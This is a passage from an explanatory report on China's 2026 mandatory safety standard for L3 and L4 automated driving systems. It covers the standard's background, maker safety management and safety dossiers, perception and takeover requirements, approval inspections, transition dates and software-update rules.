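Sources differ on how new the safety dossier is. Internet Info Agency describes it as new in the 2026 standard, while LexisNexis counts the provisions on it among those the drafters revised. They could both be right if the earlier text called for safety documents from manufacturers but did not specify how inspectors should examine them.

The narrower scope also makes the standard easier to apply. The definitions in the 2024 text extend to Level 5, at which a car can drive itself anywhere and at any time. No laboratory could choose a representative set of tests for such a car. Automated parking involves different hazards, which mostly arise at walking pace.

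### Software rules became mandatory first

The authorities had already moved from recommended to mandatory standards in other parts of the subject. GB/T 40861, a recommended standard on vehicle cybersecurity, dates from 2021. SAC assigned the project for a mandatory one in the same year, according to the drafting explanation *《汽车整车信息安全技术要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明*. That project produced GB 44495-2024, which SAMR and SAC issued on 23 August 2024 together with GB 44496-2024, on software updates, and GB 44497-2024, on data recorders for automated driving.

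GB 44495 requires carmakers to run a management system for cybersecurity. It also sets technical requirements and tests for a vehicle's external connections, communications, software updates and data. GB 44496 does the same for the process of updating software, including downloads over the air. Both standards matter more as cars take over more of the driving. An intruder who reaches the driving software of an L3 car could steer it, which is more dangerous than breaking into an ordinary car's entertainment system. An update can also change how a car drives after it has passed all its tests.

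The two standards formally took effect on 1 January 2026. An amendment of 28 January limited them to M and N vehicles and applied them to new types submitted for approval on or after 1 July 2026. A mandatory standard may also replace the recommended one for vehicle data, GB/T 44464-2024. MIIT is consulting on the replacement until 19 December 2026 and proposes that it take effect on 1 July 2028.

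This history makes the 2026 standard look less like a sudden change of policy. The cybersecurity standard also made an existing recommended text mandatory. Work on that change began more than three years before the crash that many people associate with tighter Chinese rules on assisted driving.

### The crash of March 2025 and the standard for driver assistance

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric saloon hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, and three people died. According to vehicle data published by Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its navigation-assisted driving function active when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car struck the barrier at roughly 97 km/h, within a few seconds of the warning.

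The function was L2, so the driver remained responsible, but the crash drew attention to how carmakers were selling such functions. MIIT called makers to a meeting on 16 April 2025 and told them to test combined driver assistance thoroughly, state its limits clearly and not exaggerate what it could do. Press reports of the meeting added that makers should stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for these systems. In August 2026, MIIT, the police ministry, SAMR and the environment ministry began a one-year campaign that includes checks on whether marketing matches what a product can do.

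GB 47955-2026, on combined driver assistance, is the mandatory standard that deals most directly with this kind of crash. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* reports that MIIT announced it on 2 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The standard covers systems that keep to one lane, systems that change lanes when the driver initiates it, and systems that follow a navigation route.

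*《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), the official explanation of the September 2025 draft, gives accidents as a reason for the standard. More than half of new-energy cars had L2 systems by then. The document attributes a series of crashes and wide public concern to inadequate systems and drivers' misuse of them, but it does not name any of the crashes.

The same explanation shows that the work had started more than a year before the Xiaomi crash. The project group held its first discussions in January 2024 and spent the following months studying UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems. After a meeting on 12 and 13 March 2025, just over two weeks before the crash, the group had version 0.8 of a draft. Company representatives wrote the first complete draft in Tianjin between 21 and 29 April. The drafters then asked the 137 members of a working group for comments, and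 64 of them sent a total of 1,764.

The crash may still have affected the result. SAC assigned the formal project for a mandatory standard in 2025, and the September draft contains a track test in which the car must respond to roadworks without hitting the barriers. The drafters took their test scenarios from the UN regulation, two recommended Chinese standards and typical accidents. However, the explanation does not link the roadworks test to the Anhui crash, and roadworks are an obvious hazard for any system that follows lane markings.

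The draft also sets time limits for responding to drivers who stop paying attention. If the driver looks away from the road while the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h, the system must give a first warning within 5 seconds, a stronger one within another 3, and a demand to take direct control within 5 more. If the driver still does not respond, it must start bringing the car to a stop within a further 10 seconds. Up to 23 seconds can therefore pass before the car begins to stop, and at 120 km/h it would travel more than 700 metres in that time. The system must also lock itself for a time after repeated inattention, and every car within the draft's scope must have automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Road tests last 72 hours for each type of road, so a system for both expressways and city streets needs 144 hours.

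MIIT published the version for approval in April 2026. China Daily's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the ministry stressed that drivers must remain actively engaged in driving. A maker that wants to let users look away must instead build an L3 system that meets the 2026 standard. Separate mandatory standards for driver assistance and automated driving make it harder to sell one as the other.

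The link between the crash and the 2026 standard itself is weaker. Work on the standard began in 2025, so the crash could have influenced it, but MIIT's stated reasons concern product access and the growth of the industry. The closest reference to marketing is Sun Hang's statement to Xinhua that the standard would help do away with hype. Public concern about L2 systems probably made it easier to impose strict rules on L3 as well, but this is an inference from the timing. That concern also cannot explain why MIIT and SAC had planned standards for high levels of automation since 2017, or why the ministries had been preparing L3 cars for approval since 2023.

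### From draft to issue

MIIT released the first public draft of the mandatory standard on 12 February 2026. Internet Info Agency (2026) described it that month as the first text to set safety baselines for L3.

The structure of the text hardly changed afterwards. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice of 26 March, lists technical requirements, requirements for the maker's safety assurance, criteria for vehicle types, and methods for inspecting the assurance and the safety dossier and for testing the car. Xinhua's report on the June version lists the same elements. MIIT took comments on that version for eight days, from 17 to 24 June, which was long enough to report errors or unworkable clauses but not to reopen the design of the standard. The process took about five and a half months from the first public draft to issue on 30 July.

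The driver-assistance standard took roughly ten months from its public draft in September 2025 to MIIT's announcement, and two and a half years from the first discussions. The 2026 standard took less time, probably because its drafters could build on the 2024 text and existing test methods. They were also working alongside UN negotiators on the same subject.

### The UN regulation of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a framework for automated driving systems, made up of two parallel texts, UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. It requires makers to run a safety management system throughout a product's life and to use credible tests, including simulation, track and real-world tests, according to AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. It also provides for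 monitoring once vehicles are in use.

China took a prominent part in the work on the global technical regulation but shared that work with others, though MIIT describes China as having led it. When the forum met in November 2026 to consider the next phase, the proposal had seven sponsors: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The 2026 standard resembles the UN framework in its main parts, which are a safety management system, evidence from the maker and several kinds of test. MIIT writes in its announcement that the core technical requirements remain consistent with the international regulation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* attributes to the ministry the stronger claim that the standard "fully covers" the core of the UN text. The announcement does not contain that claim, and two sets of requirements can be consistent without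 one containing everything in the other.

China also added requirements of its own. According to MIIT, the 2026 standard distinguishes L3 from L4 in more detail, requires more information and training for users, and sets out a standard system of test scenarios. Sun Hang gives electric bicycles as an example of a scenario chosen for Chinese traffic. In a Chinese city they can come from several directions at one junction, and a car trained and tested mainly on European roads may have encountered few of them.

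The UN text has no direct force in China. Global technical regulations fall under a 1998 agreement, which China has joined. A country that votes for such a regulation must put it through its own procedure for adopting technical rules, but does not have to adopt it. In China, that procedure leads to a mandatory national standard. China has not joined the 1958 agreement, which covers UN Regulation No. 185 and whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

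A European maker with an approval under UN Regulation No. 185 will therefore still have to show that its car meets the 2026 standard before selling it in China. SESEC advises European companies to identify where the two sets of requirements differ and to estimate the cost of adapting. A Chinese maker whose car meets the 2026 standard will likewise have to show that it meets the UN regulation before selling it in Europe. Sun Hang says the Chinese standard lays a foundation for mutual recognition, but it has not led to any yet.

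The differences may also grow. Under the November 2026 proposal, the UN texts would go through at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. Changes the forum adopts will bind manufacturers in China only after SAMR and SAC write them into a Chinese standard.

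## What does the standard require of the maker and the car?

The 2026 standard sets requirements for how a maker manages safety, how its automated driving system behaves, and what users are told. MIIT's announcement outlines these requirements. The distances, times and accelerations below come from reports on the June 2026 draft for approval, so the issued text may differ. Several of these reports are by motoring and technology bloggers, who read the draft closely but sometimes drew conclusions it doesn't support.

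### The maker's safety management

According to the ministry's statement in Legal Daily, a maker needs a safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement, which must cover design, production and the period after the car goes on sale. Momenta, a driving-software company, took part in discussions of the text. One of its vice-presidents, Gu Gongyao, counts seven areas rather than four because he lists the management of each of the three phases separately.

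Suppose a maker learns, a year after launch, that its cars sometimes brake hard under one kind of overhead sign. The safety policy should already specify who can switch the function off, even if the sales department objects. Risk management means working out how likely a rear-end collision is and how to make it less likely. Assurance means checking that the correction works and that staff followed the maker's procedures. Improvement could mean adding overhead signs to the simulations that every later version must pass.

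According to Xiao and Ge's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026), the safety management system must also cover software updates, accident response and supply chain risks, and regulators will be able to review it periodically. The supply chain matters because many makers buy their driving software from one company and their sensors from others. In the same reporters' Chinese article, *自动驾驶首部强标落地* (2026), Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, expects small and medium-sized makers that rely on bought-in systems to come under more pressure than those that develop and test their own.

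The maker must also run its own simulation, track and road tests during development and have the resources to do so. These are in addition to the outside laboratory's confirmation tests.

### The safety dossier

A well-run company can still build a car that drives badly. The maker therefore has to compile a safety dossier, a structured file in which it argues, with evidence, that this particular system is safe. The standard has a 17-page annex on how to write one. Working from the February consultation draft, Ge and Xiao list these contents:

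- a description of the function, including its configuration, how it operates, and the conditions for switching it on and off
- the layout of the system, with its hardware and software components and their links to the rest of the vehicle
- the risks the maker has identified, and how it has reduced, mitigated or accepted each one
- a summary of the hazard analysis and risk assessment
- the criteria for verification (whether the system meets its specification) and the targets for validation (whether a system built to that specification is safe on the road)

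The maker may accept a risk, then, but it has to record the risk and defend the decision.

The technology blog 差评 (2026) adds in *开车可以不系安全带了？自动驾驶国标到底说了啥？* that the dossier must identify the simulation software and models the maker used. Some functions must also reach ASIL D, the strictest integrity level for vehicle electronics, which the blog gives as no more than ten failures in a billion hours. If a million cars each used such a function for an hour a day, it would fail fewer than four times a year in total.

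Each part of the case must make a claim about safety, give an argument for why the claim should be true, and provide evidence to support the argument.

*Claim.* If dirt on the windscreen shortens the distance at which the front camera can detect an obstacle, the car slows down enough to stop in time.

*Argument.* The system continuously estimates how far the camera can see and keeps the car below the maximum safe speed for that distance, for example 90 km/h at 90 m. If the distance falls below 50 m, the system prompts the user to take over.

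As evidence, the maker supplies track measurements with known amounts of mud on the glass and braking tests with a fully loaded car. It also supplies several thousand simulated drives in which the camera's range falls quickly or slowly, a comparison showing that the simulator's results match those from the track, and logs from road tests in which the glass got dirty.

An inspector could still object that the evidence covers mud but not ice or low sun, and that the argument fails if the camera cannot detect that its own view is poor. The maker would then have to supply more evidence or make a narrower claim. According to 差评, inspectors check that claims, arguments and evidence are complete, traceable and reproducible. A large mileage figure would not be enough by itself, because it does not show which hazards the car met.

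### The competent and attentive driver

Under the overall safety requirement in MIIT's announcement, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver and must not create unreasonable risk for its users or anyone else on the road.

This benchmark is stricter than the average human crash record, which includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A maker could show that its cars crash less often than the average car and still fall short. However, the benchmark does not demand perfection, because even attentive human drivers sometimes misjudge things. 差评 infers that a system must recognise every object within its design operating conditions, since 应 means "must" in a Chinese standard, but the word only makes the human benchmark compulsory.

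Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark, referring to careful and competent drivers. In June 2026, the British government began consulting on the principles it will use to authorise self-driving vehicles (*Automated vehicles*, 2026).

One objection to the wording is that nobody can test a car against it. A laboratory has to decide what a competent and attentive driver would have done, and two laboratories may decide differently. The "reasonable control strategies" of the 2024 text had the same problem. Accident figures do not help much before a car goes on sale. If attentive drivers caused one fatal crash per 100 million km, a maker would need about 300 million km without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its system was no worse. All the test cars in China together had driven 220 million km by October 2026.

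The standard divides driving into scenarios and sets limits for some of them, such as a one-second gap after a lane change or ten seconds for the user to take over. A laboratory can check these limits without having to imagine what an ideal driver would do.

I expect this to help a lot on a motorway, where most traffic moves in one direction and much of good driving can be described in terms of distances and times.

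Numerical limits cover less of what good driving requires in a city. A good urban driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars slows down before any child appears, and that anticipation is hard to express as a number. The result there depends on which scenarios the laboratory picks and how inspectors judge the dossier. A car could also meet every limit and still perform worse than an attentive driver in a situation that no scenario covers. The general benchmark still applies in such a situation, but applying it is a matter of judgement, especially for L4 cars in cities.

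### Four kinds of situation

The driving requirements cover normal driving, risky situations, failures, and the approach to the limits of the design operating conditions.

L3 systems are mainly meant for motorways and urban expressways. According to 差评, an L3 system that also drives in town must at least be able to follow a lane, change lanes and cross junctions as part of normal driving. The motoring blog 汽车显微镜 notes an exception for roundabouts (*中国L3/L4自动驾驶新国标具体要求有哪些？*, 2026). An L4 system must also be able to reverse and make a U-turn.

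The draft has more than three pages of rules on lane changes. According to 差评's summary, from one second after the lane change the car behind must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap between the two cars must be at least one second. If the system detects no vehicle in the other lane, it must still assume that a car is approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit.

Suppose an automated car changes lanes at 100 km/h where the limit is 120 km/h, and the hypothetical car behind is travelling at 150 km/h. The gap between them shrinks by about 14 m in the first second, and by another 32 m while the car behind slows to 100 km/h at 3 m/s². That car must then still be one second, or 28 m, behind. The automated car therefore needs about 74 m of clear road behind it when it finishes the lane change, and more when it begins. Few human drivers leave that much room. 差评 expects automated cars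 to drive more conservatively as a result, which may frustrate their users on a crowded road.

The system must also recognise police cars, fire engines and ambulances on duty. According to a passage of the draft quoted in *L3L4自动驾驶新国标，可能不是你想的那样，三句话给你讲明白* (图说汽车, 2026), an L4 system must follow the hand signals of a police officer directing traffic, while an L3 system may either follow them or start handing over to the user.

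A risky situation is one where someone else does something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply or riding out from behind a stopped bus. The driver benchmark matters most in these situations because the outcome depends on how early the car notices the danger and how well it responds.

Failures may affect the sensors, the computer or the vehicle itself. The system needs a fallback when part of it stops working, but the maker can choose which kind. Examples from 差评 are a second sensor of the same kind, a sensor of another kind, or a complete backup system. For a gradual loss of performance, 图说汽车 reports that the draft requires a suitable strategy, such as driving more slowly or disabling the function, but does not require duplicate hardware. A maker could even use a single camera in one direction if it could prove that this was safe over the life of the car, though proving that would be hard.

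It is often possible to predict when a car will reach the limits of its design operating conditions, but heavy rain or an unmapped building site may come with much less warning than the end of a motorway.

### How far the car must see

The draft requires the system to detect objects at least 50 m ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h and at least 130 m ahead at 120 km/h. Between those speeds, the required distance rises linearly, according to 汽车显微镜. The system must also cover at least 9 m to each side of the car's centre line. Motorway lanes are 3.75 m wide, so this covers the whole of the next lane and most of the one beyond it.

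Whether 130 m is enough depends on how hard the car brakes. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The table uses 5 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road but short of an emergency stop. This rate is illustrative and does not come from the standard.

| Speed | Required forward detection | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Distance left | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
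| 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) | 50 m | 28 m | 22 m | 1.3 s |
| 90 km/h (25 m/s) | 90 m | 62.5 m | 27.5 m | 1.1 s |
| 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) | 130 m | 111 m | 19 m | 0.6 s |

At 120 km/h the system has roughly 0.6 seconds to recognise a stationary lorry, decide to brake and build up brake pressure. At 60 km/h it has more than twice as long. This time shrinks as speed rises because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the required detection distance grows only linearly.

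At 120 km/h, the car would have about 1.5 seconds to react if it could brake at 7 m/s². On a wet road where it managed only 4 m/s², it would need 139 m to stop and would hit the lorry even if it braked at once. The 130 m minimum for the sensors therefore does not guarantee that the car can stop in all weathers. A maker that includes heavy rain in the design operating conditions would have to show that the car slows down, detects obstacles from further away or can steer round them.

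These distances also gave rise to a false report that spread in June 2026. According to the report, L3 cars must have both cameras and millimetre-wave radar, L4 cars must add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the standard bans camera-only systems. Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, reports that Yu Tao, a vice-president of the carmaker Xpeng, rejected the claim on 20 June and pointed out that the draft does not mention lidar. 图说汽车 found only the general term "perception system" in the text. After the standard came out, Cui Dongshu likewise said in Economic Information Daily's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) that the choice of sensors is open.

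*新国标对L3和L4级自动驾驶车辆分别提出了哪些硬件冗余要求？* (汽车显微镜, 2026) makes the claim more carefully. It accepts that the draft names no sensors, but argues that L3 cars will in practice need two kinds to meet the performance limits, and L4 cars three. An L3 car must keep driving safely while its user gets ready to take over, so it would need a second kind of sensor in case low sun or a rainstorm blinds the camera. An L4 car would need a third because, if the second broke down in the same rainstorm, nothing would be left to guide the car to the roadside.

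The point about several sensors failing together is sound, and many makers will probably combine different types for that reason. But lidar is still not required, because a maker can exclude rainstorms from the design operating conditions, lower the speed in poor visibility or use radar as the second sensor. The blog also puts the useful range of cameras at 50 to 80 m, without giving a source. A car with that range would fail the 130 m requirement at 120 km/h, but a maker can disprove the figure for its own car by measuring the cameras' range.

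### L3: monitoring the user and handing over

An L3 system must monitor whether the user is able to take over. Sun Hang told Xinhua that the system must check whether the user is in the driver's seat with the seat belt fastened. It must also judge the user's condition at least every 30 seconds, using at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head.

An L2 car must warn its driver after a few seconds of looking away, whereas an L3 user may look away but may not fall asleep or climb into the back. This distinction may be hard to apply in practice, since people lower their heads to read a phone as well as when they fall asleep. According to 差评, the system warns a user who seems unfit to take over and, if there is still no reaction, stops the car at the roadside.

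A car travelling at 120 km/h covers a kilometre in 30 seconds, so a user who dozes off just after one check could be asleep for that whole distance before the next. The system is still driving during this time, but there is danger if it requests a takeover while the user is asleep. The procedure for an unanswered takeover request has to cover this case.

The draft requires the system to issue the takeover request by sound, light and touch at least 10 seconds before the user has to act. The 2023 pilot guide set no minimum lead time. If the user does not respond, the request must intensify within 4 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has the same 4-second limit. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) lists that regulation as one of the drafters' references.

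At 120 km/h the car travels about 333 m in 10 seconds, more than two and a half times the 130 m at which it must be able to detect an obstacle. If the sensors first detect a lorry at 130 m, the system therefore cannot rely on a takeover request and has to brake or steer round the lorry itself. Takeover requests suit events the car can predict by other means, such as the end of a motorway shown on the map, and faults that still let it drive for a while.

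If the 10 seconds pass without a response, or a severe failure leaves no time for a request, the system starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre. Sun Hang says the goal for L3 is to move the car to the side of the road, where it can stand safely without obstructing traffic. This may mean slowing down and changing lanes several times. 差评 reports that a car that can no longer reach the roadside must stop safely in its own lane. This is a poor place to stop on a motorway, but a car that has lost steering control may have no alternative.

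The 10-second figure is a design requirement for the car, and a technical standard cannot allocate liability. Some commentators have also read it as a rule about blame, including Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology, who told Economic Information Daily that the standard makes drivers responsible for accidents if they fail to take over in time.

### L4: no driver to fall back on

An L4 system's minimal-risk manoeuvre must bring the vehicle to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. Sun Hang describes this as stricter than the L3 requirement. A motorway hard shoulder might do for an L3 car whose user will soon wake up and drive on, but it is a worse place to leave an L4 car's passengers, who may not be able to drive.

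The system also may not rely on remote assistance to perform the driving task, as Ian reports from the June draft. Robotaxi companies employ people in control rooms who can see through a car's cameras and help when it is stuck. They might confirm, for example, that the car may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van. The system must still steer, brake, watch for oncoming traffic and stop if the situation changes. If a remote operator had to brake for a pedestrian, a half-second delay in the mobile network would let a car going 50 km/h travel another 7 m, and a lost connection in a tunnel would leave nobody driving.

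The standard bans cars from depending on remote staff for safety, but it does not forbid companies from using them. Article 46 of Chongqing's regulations, in force since November 2026, expressly includes takeover by a remote safety officer through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Shanghai's testing rules require a company to get staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. A company can follow these local rules and meet the national standard as long as its cars stay safe when the remote officer does nothing.

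### What the user must know

The standard requires the system to activate and exit safely, and the car to show clearly whether the system is ready, active or off. A user who wrongly thinks the system is driving can cause a crash. The signals matter most in cars that offer L2 on some roads and L3 on others, because the car may steer itself at both levels but the user's duties are very different.

The maker must also explain the automation level, what the system can and cannot do, how it controls the car, and when the user's role changes. For an L3 motorway system, useful instructions would cover whether it works in rain, what a takeover request sounds like, and where the car will try to stop if nobody responds. SESEC writes that makers must publish this information on dashboards and websites as well as in the manual. MIIT's Chinese text is less strict: it requires makers to inform users clearly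 and allows them to use websites and in-car screens in addition to the manual.

The announcement also mentions training in operating the system but does not give its length or form. Article 102 of the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would go further, requiring makers and importers to train owners, supply easily understood manuals and videos on driving and emergencies, and truthfully disclose the design operating conditions. It would also ban advertising that contradicts those conditions. These duties are only proposed, whereas the information duties in the 2026 standard apply from 1 July 2027.

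## What does mandatory status change for the approval of new models?

From 1 July 2027, MIIT will judge new L3 and L4 models against one national minimum. Until then it decides case by case under the access pilot, which is still running in December 2026. Carmakers outside the pilot gain most, because they can now see in advance what requirements their cars and organisations must meet. Private buyers gain less, because the standard does not set rules on who may own such a car or where it may drive itself.

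### One minimum in place of separate test plans

Because each maker in the pilot proposes its own test plan, two makers can face rather different tests. An outsider can't tell from the Arcfox's higher speed cap whether BAIC had a better system than Changan or had simply asked for a higher one.

The 2026 standard sets the same requirements for both. Under the June draft, a system that gave its user only 8 seconds to take over would fail, regardless of which company made it or which city wanted it. The standard still leaves room for judgement, because makers choose their own design operating conditions and inspectors decide whether a safety dossier is convincing.

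| | Access pilot, since November 2023 | 2026 standard, from 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers covered | Those in consortia that the four ministries select | Every maker of an L3 or L4 model within the scope |
| Technical requirements | "Reasonable" strategies, with few figures | A driver benchmark, with figures for many situations |
| Assessment | A plan that the maker proposes and two ministries confirm | Three inspections, with tests under national methods |
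| Roads, speed cap and operator | MIIT sets them for each model | Outside the standard |
| Person at the wheel of an L3 car | A safety officer who watches the road | A user who may look away but must be able to take over |
| Outcome | Conditional product access | Proof of compliance; MIIT still decides on access |

The two sets of rules are poorly matched in how they treat the driver. If both apply after July 2027, makers will have to build and test monitoring for ordinary users, even though those users cannot yet use the car.

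### The three inspections

MIIT's announcement sets out inspections of the maker's safety capability, the safety dossier, and the car itself, which goes through confirmatory tests. Outside laboratories run the tests, but the announcement does not specify who carries out the other two inspections. MIIT already runs the technical review of ordinary models, and in the pilot it commissions a technical body to evaluate the makers' evidence, so it will probably use a similar body for those two.

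Inspectors begin by checking whether the company's safety management is complete and robust, which in practice means looking for signs that people use it. They might ask for records like those the pilot guide requires makers to keep: a database of their sensors' suppliers and performance figures, network logs for at least six months, and records of every software update until ten years after production ends. A maker could fail because nobody recorded who released the last version of the driving software, or because its contract with a software supplier gives it no access to the supplier's hazard analysis. These questions can come up again in later periodic reviews.

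They then examine the dossier for the particular model, again for completeness and robustness. A competent company can still fail at this stage. Its evidence may come from version 3.1 of the software when the submitted car runs version 3.2. Or the design operating conditions may include night driving when nearly all the road tests took place by day, in which case the maker has to supply the missing evidence or remove night driving from those conditions.

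The laboratory tests come last and are confirmatory. The laboratory checks a sample of the maker's claims on a track, on public roads and in simulation, under the three recommended standards for these methods. Suppose the dossier claims that the car, travelling at any speed up to 60 km/h, can stop for an electric bicycle crossing its path. On the track, the car stops in time at 40 km/h but hits the dummy bicycle at 55 km/h. The maker can correct the software, but it also has to explain why its own tests missed the fault, because other claims in the dossier may rely on the same tests.

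CCTV Finance, the state broadcaster's business channel, marks simulation as optional in *智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全国标发布！核心要点梳理* (2026). That may be true of some laboratory tests, but the maker's own tests during development must include simulation.

Each inspection makes up for a weakness in the others. A laboratory can stage perhaps a few hundred situations, far fewer than a car meets in a year of driving. The two earlier inspections examine how the maker searched for dangers that the laboratory will never stage. Those inspections depend heavily on the maker's own documents, but the tests let an outsider check whether the documents describe the real car.

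### Does the pilot end in July 2027?

MIIT's announcement doesn't state whether the pilot will end, continue or turn into ordinary product access. In it, the ministry promises only to strengthen product access management and issue further supporting standards. The pilot guide has no closing date either. Work on a second batch of pilots was under way in October 2026, which suggests that the ministry didn't intend to close the programme eight months later.

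The pilot was always meant to be temporary, and the 2022 consultation draft was already written with complete systems for product access and road safety in view. The 2026 standard supplies much of what was missing for product access. The road safety system depends mainly on the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which is still in draft.

The latest national plan is no more definite. On 10 September 2026 nine central agencies issued an industry plan up to 2030. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, it calls for orderly progress on product access and road use, better access requirements, and large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030. It also calls for these vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers, which is more than the 2026 standard requires. Because the plan is a statement of policy, regulators cannot reject a car for falling short of it, but it suggests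 that the minimum will rise.

As of August 2026, MIIT was still preparing another instrument that could replace part of the pilot. China News Jingwei's *四部门：持续整治汽车行业网络乱象，严打虚假宣传等行为* (2026) reports that four agencies want to speed up new measures on access for makers and products that use new technologies, processes or materials. These measures cover the same subject as the exemption in Article 24 of the 2018 access measures, and would presumably give that exemption a fuller procedure.

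The pilot and the standard will probably overlap for a time. New models would have to meet the standard, and the pilot would continue to set the conditions for using them on the road. But the argument for ordinary product access will get stronger. Makers needed an exemption because the access rules had no test for self-driving cars, and the rules will include one from July 2027.

### When each model has to comply

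Ian reports that the June 2026 draft requires newly approved models to comply from the date the standard takes effect, and models that already have approval to comply from the thirteenth month after that. If July 2027 counts as the first month, the thirteenth is July 2028. MIIT's announcement of the issued standard gives only the general date of 1 July 2027, so the later date comes only from the draft.

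The wording matters for a model that is partway through approval. Suppose a maker applies in May 2027 and MIIT grants approval in September. The car must comply at once if the approval date counts, but if the application date counts, the maker could argue that its model is not new. The authorities chose the application date for the mandatory standards on cybersecurity and software updates. A cautious maker that applies in the spring of 2027 will prepare for the new standard anyway.

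For new models, the standard takes effect eleven months after issue. The trade news service CCTIME writes in *强制国标落地，高阶自动驾驶驶入规范化发展新阶段* (2026) that the industry has more than a year to adapt, but only makers with approved models have that long. The safety dossier for a new model should document decisions that engineers made years earlier, so a maker that kept poor records in 2025 cannot easily recreate them in 2027.

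### An L3 car approved in December 2025

The Changan Deepal SL03 already has conditional access, so under the reported dates Changan may keep building it to the approved design until the end of June 2028, after which new cars of this model must meet the standard. The approval could lapse sooner if MIIT limited it to a shorter period.

Changan already has much of the evidence, from the pilot's assessment and its regular reports on the cars in use. Few competitors will have comparable evidence from real traffic, although Changan's reports describe cars with a safety officer at the wheel.

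The requirement for a minimal-risk manoeuvre could still cause trouble for the Deepal. The manoeuvre may take several lane changes, but MIIT has approved the car for L3 driving only within a single lane. That restriction covers normal driving, and the system may be able to change lanes in an emergency. If it cannot, Changan will have to add that ability or persuade inspectors that stopping in the lane is acceptable for a car that only drives itself in slow queues.

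Cars that operators registered in 2026 left the factory before the standard applied to them. The reported transition concerns models in production and does not require owners to refit older cars, although the pilot's rules would still let the authorities suspend a system they consider dangerous.

Changan could also drop the L3 function and sell the same body with L2 driver assistance. The car would then have to meet the mandatory standard for driver assistance instead of the 2026 standard.

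### A new L3 model filed in August 2027

For example, a maker outside the pilot might apply in August 2027 for approval of an L3 saloon that can drive itself on motorways at up to 120 km/h. It would get no transition period. It would need MIIT's approval as a vehicle maker, if it didn't already have it, and would then have to pass the three inspections.

The saloon has to meet the 2026 standard as well as those on cybersecurity, software updates, data recorders and general vehicle safety. If it also offers L2 assistance in town, that function has to meet the driver-assistance standard. A laboratory can run some of the tests on the same car, but each test has its own pass mark.

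Even if the saloon passes everything, MIIT still decides whether to grant access and on what conditions. If the pilot's rules apply to every L3 model, the maker also needs an operator, a city government willing to take part and a place in a selection round, and it can sell the car only for fleet use, not to families. If MIIT has moved L3 cars to ordinary product access, the maker needs none of these and can sell the car to consumers. As of December 2026, MIIT had not announced which rules would apply. The draft traffic law would add a separate test of whether the car obeys traffic rules.

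Timing is hard to predict too. Fixed requirements should reduce debate about what to test, but the first inspectors will be new to reviewing these dossiers, and several makers may apply at once. If approval took eighteen months, as it did for the first two pilot models after selection, a model submitted in August 2027 would be approved in early 2029.

### An approved car whose software changes

Regulators continue to control software after approval, because an update can change how the car drives. The 2021 ban on unapproved downloads of automated driving functions still applies, and the pilot guide has the most detailed procedure for updates. Before any online update, the maker files it with MIIT. If the update affects the automated driving function, the maker must also obtain MIIT's approval, and MIIT passes the file to the police ministry. The operator may refuse the update. If it accepts,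 the car must be parked and out of service during the installation. If the installation fails, the car must return to a usable earlier version or stay in a safe state.

In February 2025 MIIT and SAMR finalised a notice on product access, recalls and online updates. Its consultation draft, *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知（征求意见稿）*, deals mostly with L2 cars. The draft adds technical details of driver assistance and online updating to the parameters that a maker submits for approval, and includes them in production checks. A maker that changes one of these parameters through an online update therefore changes something MIIT has approved. The draft also lets the two authorities adjust the list as standards change, so they could add parameters for L3 systems.

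Imagine an L3 motorway system with approval up to 80 km/h, for which the maker prepares three updates.

A new screen layout for the music player does not affect how the car drives, so the maker files the update with MIIT and then releases it, provided that the layout does not hide the signals that show whether the automated driving system is active.

A second update corrects late recognition of traffic cones. It changes how the car drives, so under the pilot guide it needs approval even though it makes the car safer. If the fault amounts to a safety defect, the maker also has to file a recall plan with SAMR, even when the remedy is a download. The maker would be wise to switch the function off near roadworks while it waits. Requiring approval for urgent corrections may keep cars driving with a known fault for longer, but without that requirement a maker could send an untested correction to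 a hundred thousand cars in one night.

The last update raises the top speed to 100 km/h, which widens the design operating conditions. The June draft requires the car to detect objects about 77 m ahead at 80 km/h and about 103 m ahead at 100 km/h, so the old test results no longer cover the faster version. Since the draft's criteria for vehicle types include the design operating conditions, the maker may well have to treat this version as a new model, with an extended dossier and new laboratory tests.

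The mandatory standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, covers the updating process in all of these cases. Compliance can show that the right file reached the right car intact, but not that the new software drives well, which the 2026 standard covers. Article 96 of the draft traffic law would ban any person or company from changing an automated driving function without authorisation.

### Production checks, recalls and penalties

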